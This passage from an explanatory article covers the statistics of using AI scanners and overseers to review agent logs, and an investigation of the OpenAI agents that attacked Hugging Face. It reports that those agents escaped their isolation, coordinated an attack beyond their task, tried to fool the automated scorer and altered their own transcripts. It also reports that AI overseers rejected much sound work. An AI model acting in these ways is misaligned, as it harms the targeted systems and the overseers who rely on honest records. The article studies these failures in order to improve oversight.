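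A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, largely agreed with the scanner on one of the questions, though the two may share blind spots.

### Ninety faults among 1,089 flags

A scanner can do well in validation and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 logs, of which 0.1% are faulty, and a scanner with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 faulty logs. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound logs. Reviewers receive 1,089 flagged logs, and only 90 of them, about 8%, contain a fault.

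In general, if p is the share of logs with a fault, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate:

> Precision = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows what happens to the same 100,000 logs when one of these numbers changes.

| Faulty logs | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
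| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

Raising the hit rate from 90% to 99% catches nine more faults but barely changes the share of flags that are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original value raises that share to almost half.

The original scanner would still save a lot of work. At the average reading speed used earlier, one person would need about 29 years to read 100,000 logs of 10,000 tokens each, but only about 14 weeks to read the 1,089 flagged ones. If the scanner cited the passage behind each flag and a reviewer needed two minutes to check it, reviewing all the flags would take about 36 hours. But the reviewer would dismiss about 11 false flags for every real fault, and might start dismissing flags too quickly.

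A second scanner could check the flagged logs. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 faulty logs and only about 10 of the 999 sound ones, but the two scanners together would miss 19 faults instead of 10. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a passage that misleads one model may well mislead another. Dubois and colleagues suggest a safer way to use several models, which is to have people read the logs on which the models disagree.

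Finding out how many faults the scanner misses is harder still. The 98,911 logs left unflagged after the first scan include only ten faulty ones, so a random sample of 400 has only about a 4% chance of containing any. The organisation could use a broader scanner to collect likely cases for people to label, or write artificial ones, as Dubois and colleagues suggest. But artificial faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

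The share of faulty logs in the validation set also affects the F1 score. The scanner in this example would score 0.94 on a set in which half the logs were faulty, but 0.15 on the 100,000 logs, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. An organisation that reports an error rate therefore needs to give the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, along with the share of faulty logs in the sample.

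### When 83% agreement means little

Researchers often report how frequently a detector agrees with a person, and this figure can be misleading in a similar way. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result on about 15% of calls. They then audited the detectors that labelled the agents' logs. These detectors used fixed rules and no language model. One rule labelled a result as verified if the agent repeated the same calculation.

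One of the researchers reviewed 81 of this detector's labels and agreed with 67 (83%). Readers can reconstruct the full comparison from the published counts.

| | Person: verified | Person: not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: not verified | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

Since 75 of the 81 human labels are negative, a detector that always answered "not verified" would agree with the person 93% of the time without ever finding a case of verification. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance:

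> κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The detector labeled 16 of the 81 logs "verified", and the person labeled 6 that way. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "verified" for (16 ÷ 81) × (6 ÷ 81) = 1.5% of logs and "not verified" for (65 ÷ 81) × (75 ÷ 81) = 74.3%, so expected agreement is 75.8%. Observed agreement was 82.7%, which gives a kappa of (0.827 − 0.758) ÷ (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

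The table is more useful than either summary figure. Only 4 of the detector's 16 "verified" labels were right, mainly because it counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. The detector found 4 of the 6 cases in which the person thought the agent had verified a result, but that is too few cases for a reliable hit rate (95% confidence interval 22% to 96%).

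The reviewer's labels aren't a reliable standard either. The reviewer chose which logs to examine and could see the automatic labels, which probably increased the agreement. Two other people labelled 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing any earlier labels. They agreed on 30, which again gives a kappa of 0.29, and no detector could match both of them on the other 10.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as verification. In one log, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model used 6 in its next step without rerunning the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy. The detector recorded no verification, which is correct under its rule, but the final answer was right. This is a success if reviewers want to know whether agents notice faulty tools, but a failure if they want agents to tell people about them. An error rate is meaningful only if the definition of verification specifies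 whether cases like this count.

Changing a detector can also change the results from the same logs. Adeniji and colleagues revised another rule, which traced whether the calculator's wrong values affected later steps. For one model, the number of wrong values whose effect the detector couldn't determine fell from 12 to 2 out of 17. Anyone who compares two such reports therefore needs to know which version of the detector produced each.

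### AI overseers that reject sound work

Some organisations go further than searching for a particular behaviour and have one AI system decide whether to accept another's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models make such decisions, using 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. An assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets every requirement or fails exactly one. When it fails one, the evidence always includes the review that shows the failure.

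The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same, and changed only the assistant's account of how it had reached its choice. Some overseers' prompts contained no account, and others contained a four-step summary. In a more detailed account, the assistant claimed to have checked each requirement in turn. In the longest, it also claimed to have re-examined one requirement. When the recommendation was faulty, this was the requirement that the restaurant didn't meet. The accounts came from templates, so they weren't records of real work.

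The table covers the judgments in which the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described.

| Assistant's account | Faulty recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The last column measures the decision criterion:

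> c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative value means the overseer is inclined to reject, and the more negative the value, the stronger the inclination. These AI overseers became more suspicious as the account grew more detailed, and they rejected more work that was sound. People who worry about AI overseers often expect the opposite, that an impressive account will make the overseers too trusting.

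Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the overseers' criterion for judging work faulty but didn't change their ability to distinguish sound work from faulty work. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the claim about ability is less certain. Overseers missed 1.4% of the faulty recommendations with no account (about 4 of 285) and none with the detailed account. When hit rates are this close to 100%, a few judgments can change d′ substantially. If the overseers had also missed four errors with the detailed account, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. Errors that are harder to catch would provide a better test of whether the accounts affect ability.

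The size of the increase also varied greatly by model. The longest account raised Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate from 58% to 96%, and the rates for Gemma 3 and MiniMax M2.5 rose by more than 20 percentage points. The rates for two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence would not have helped anyone find its mistakes, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when the model accepted one.

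Labelling each review with the restaurant's name cut the false-alarm rate with the longest account from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3. Before the change, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting sound work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. None gave that reason afterwards. For an agent log, the equivalent would be to attach each tool output to the claim it supports. Even with the labels, longer accounts increased false alarms in the three susceptible models, often because the models treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

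The extra suspicion is more worthwhile when faults are common. When half of the work is faulty, as in this experiment, switching from no account to a detailed one is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At the 0.1% fault rate in the screening example, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as bad. An overseer that rejected 60% of sound work would also send almost 60,000 of the 99,900 sound logs back to people, who adopted the system because they couldn't read that many.

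The human reviewers in the web-agent studies made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but an organisation can't assume a display that works for people will also suit an AI overseer. Chen and colleagues suggest testing overseers on work known to be sound, and removing or shortening the worker's account if it makes them reject too much of it.

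### The Hugging Face investigation

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, but nobody knew them for the real incident studied in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In July and August 2026, the three investigators used analysis agents to examine the logs of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

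OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they had started looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Under Dubois and colleagues' revised definition, an agent that gave up and correctly reported that its task was impossible would have counted as refusing. An investigator who relied on that scanner could have mistaken some of the best-behaved agents for uncooperative ones.

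The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run and its raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The transcripts were extremely long, but OpenAI didn't allow the investigators to publish the exact lengths.

Because of this volume, Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They used about $400,000 in free API credits for this and for experiments. Even if they had spent all of it on reading transcripts, that would have been only about $300 per transcript. A person takes roughly 50 hours to read a million tokens, and someone who spent that long on each transcript would have to work for $6 an hour to match that price.

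### Finding out what was missing

The record improved because the investigators kept pointing out its gaps. They had planned one two-day visit. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back. After they noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts for a third visit. A small fraction of the relevant messages and activity was still missing, including messages from other, less important boards the agents had used.

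Investigators can estimate how complete a collection of transcripts is by taking a random sample of messages and looking for each sender's transcript. Suppose they sample 100 messages and find the sender's transcript for 90 of them. The collection then covers the senders of about 90% of all messages, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 82% to 95%. But agents that wrote a lot are more likely to appear in the sample, and agents that only read the board can't appear at all, so the share of agents covered could be quite different from 90%.

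Wijk and colleagues also had to reconstruct the message timestamps behind their activity charts, and they warn that these may contain small errors. Errors of a few seconds don't matter on a chart of messages per hour. The happened-before rule can help date a message. If a timestamped transcript shows an agent reading a message at 14:05, the message must have been sent by then.

Having both the messages and the transcripts also let the investigators follow assignments from one agent to the next. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. Of 30 randomly selected agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Someone reading a single transcript might have seen only an instruction from another agent, without knowing where it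 originated.

### Mistakes in the analysis

One error that Wijk and colleagues describe could have affected their whole account of how the agents organised themselves. The term "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages and reasoning. The investigators thought it was a phase of one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually referring to the coordinator. If they had stopped after the two days they first planned, they might have published the mistake.

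The readers in Boyce and colleagues' matching games had the same trouble with nicknames that players had invented among themselves. The OpenAI agents' shorthand was much denser. One agent's request to another was a long string of capitalised words, abbreviations and agents' names, joined by underscores. An analysis agent can search every message for a term much faster than a person can, but if it guesses the term's meaning wrong, the error will affect every summary that uses the term.

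The investigators also had a model sort the messages by purpose. It was especially poor at distinguishing direct attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories in their chart. This made the chart less detailed but more reliable. Merging categories is sensible when a model can't tell them apart.

Another risk is that a summary repeats the language of the agent it describes. The agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen an answer obtained in a way they thought would disqualify them. If an analysis agent reported that "the agent was poisoned and sought a remedy", the summary would be accurate in the agents' terms but would make attempted cheating sound like a misfortune. A reviewer who read only the summary could not easily notice the problem.

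An analysis agent might also mislead investigators. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues unusually high limits on model use for the analysis, so at least some of it presumably ran on OpenAI's own models. The agents under investigation included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. Dubois and colleagues warn that models used as graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. This bias could unintentionally soften a summary, and a deceptive model could leave out the worst passages. Investigators can guard against both by giving the same transcripts to another developer's models and reading the passages on which the reports differ.

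The transcripts weren't entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale alterations to entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which would be about 90 of the 1,300. An analysis agent that accepts an altered entry will repeat it, so investigators need to compare important entries with records the agents couldn't reach.

The agents believed, apparently wrongly, that the automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the scorer rather than people. The agents seemed to have no interest in disguising their reasoning, and the investigators relied on it to work out why agents had joined the attack. According to that reasoning, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the others.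 This may not fully explain their behaviour, but a list of their commands wouldn't have suggested it. The episode also shows that automated log reading can change the logs, because an agent that expects a model to read its transcript may try to influence what the model finds.

### What outsiders can check

Readers of the published report have much less evidence than the investigators had. The private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 passages, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In a few places they weren't sure what the original meant, and they marked those words in the paraphrase.

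OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. They took no payment and stand by their findings, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

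The investigation was also limited to the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. It left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing another incident. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators didn't see it before publication or check its claims.

Outsiders can't check the report's figures, such as its count of 700 agents that joined the attack. They would need the transcripts, the instructions given to the analysis agents and a hand-labelled sample showing how often those agents were wrong. A developer could let a second team of investigators repeat part of the analysis on the same transcripts, under the same confidentiality terms, without publishing any more of them.
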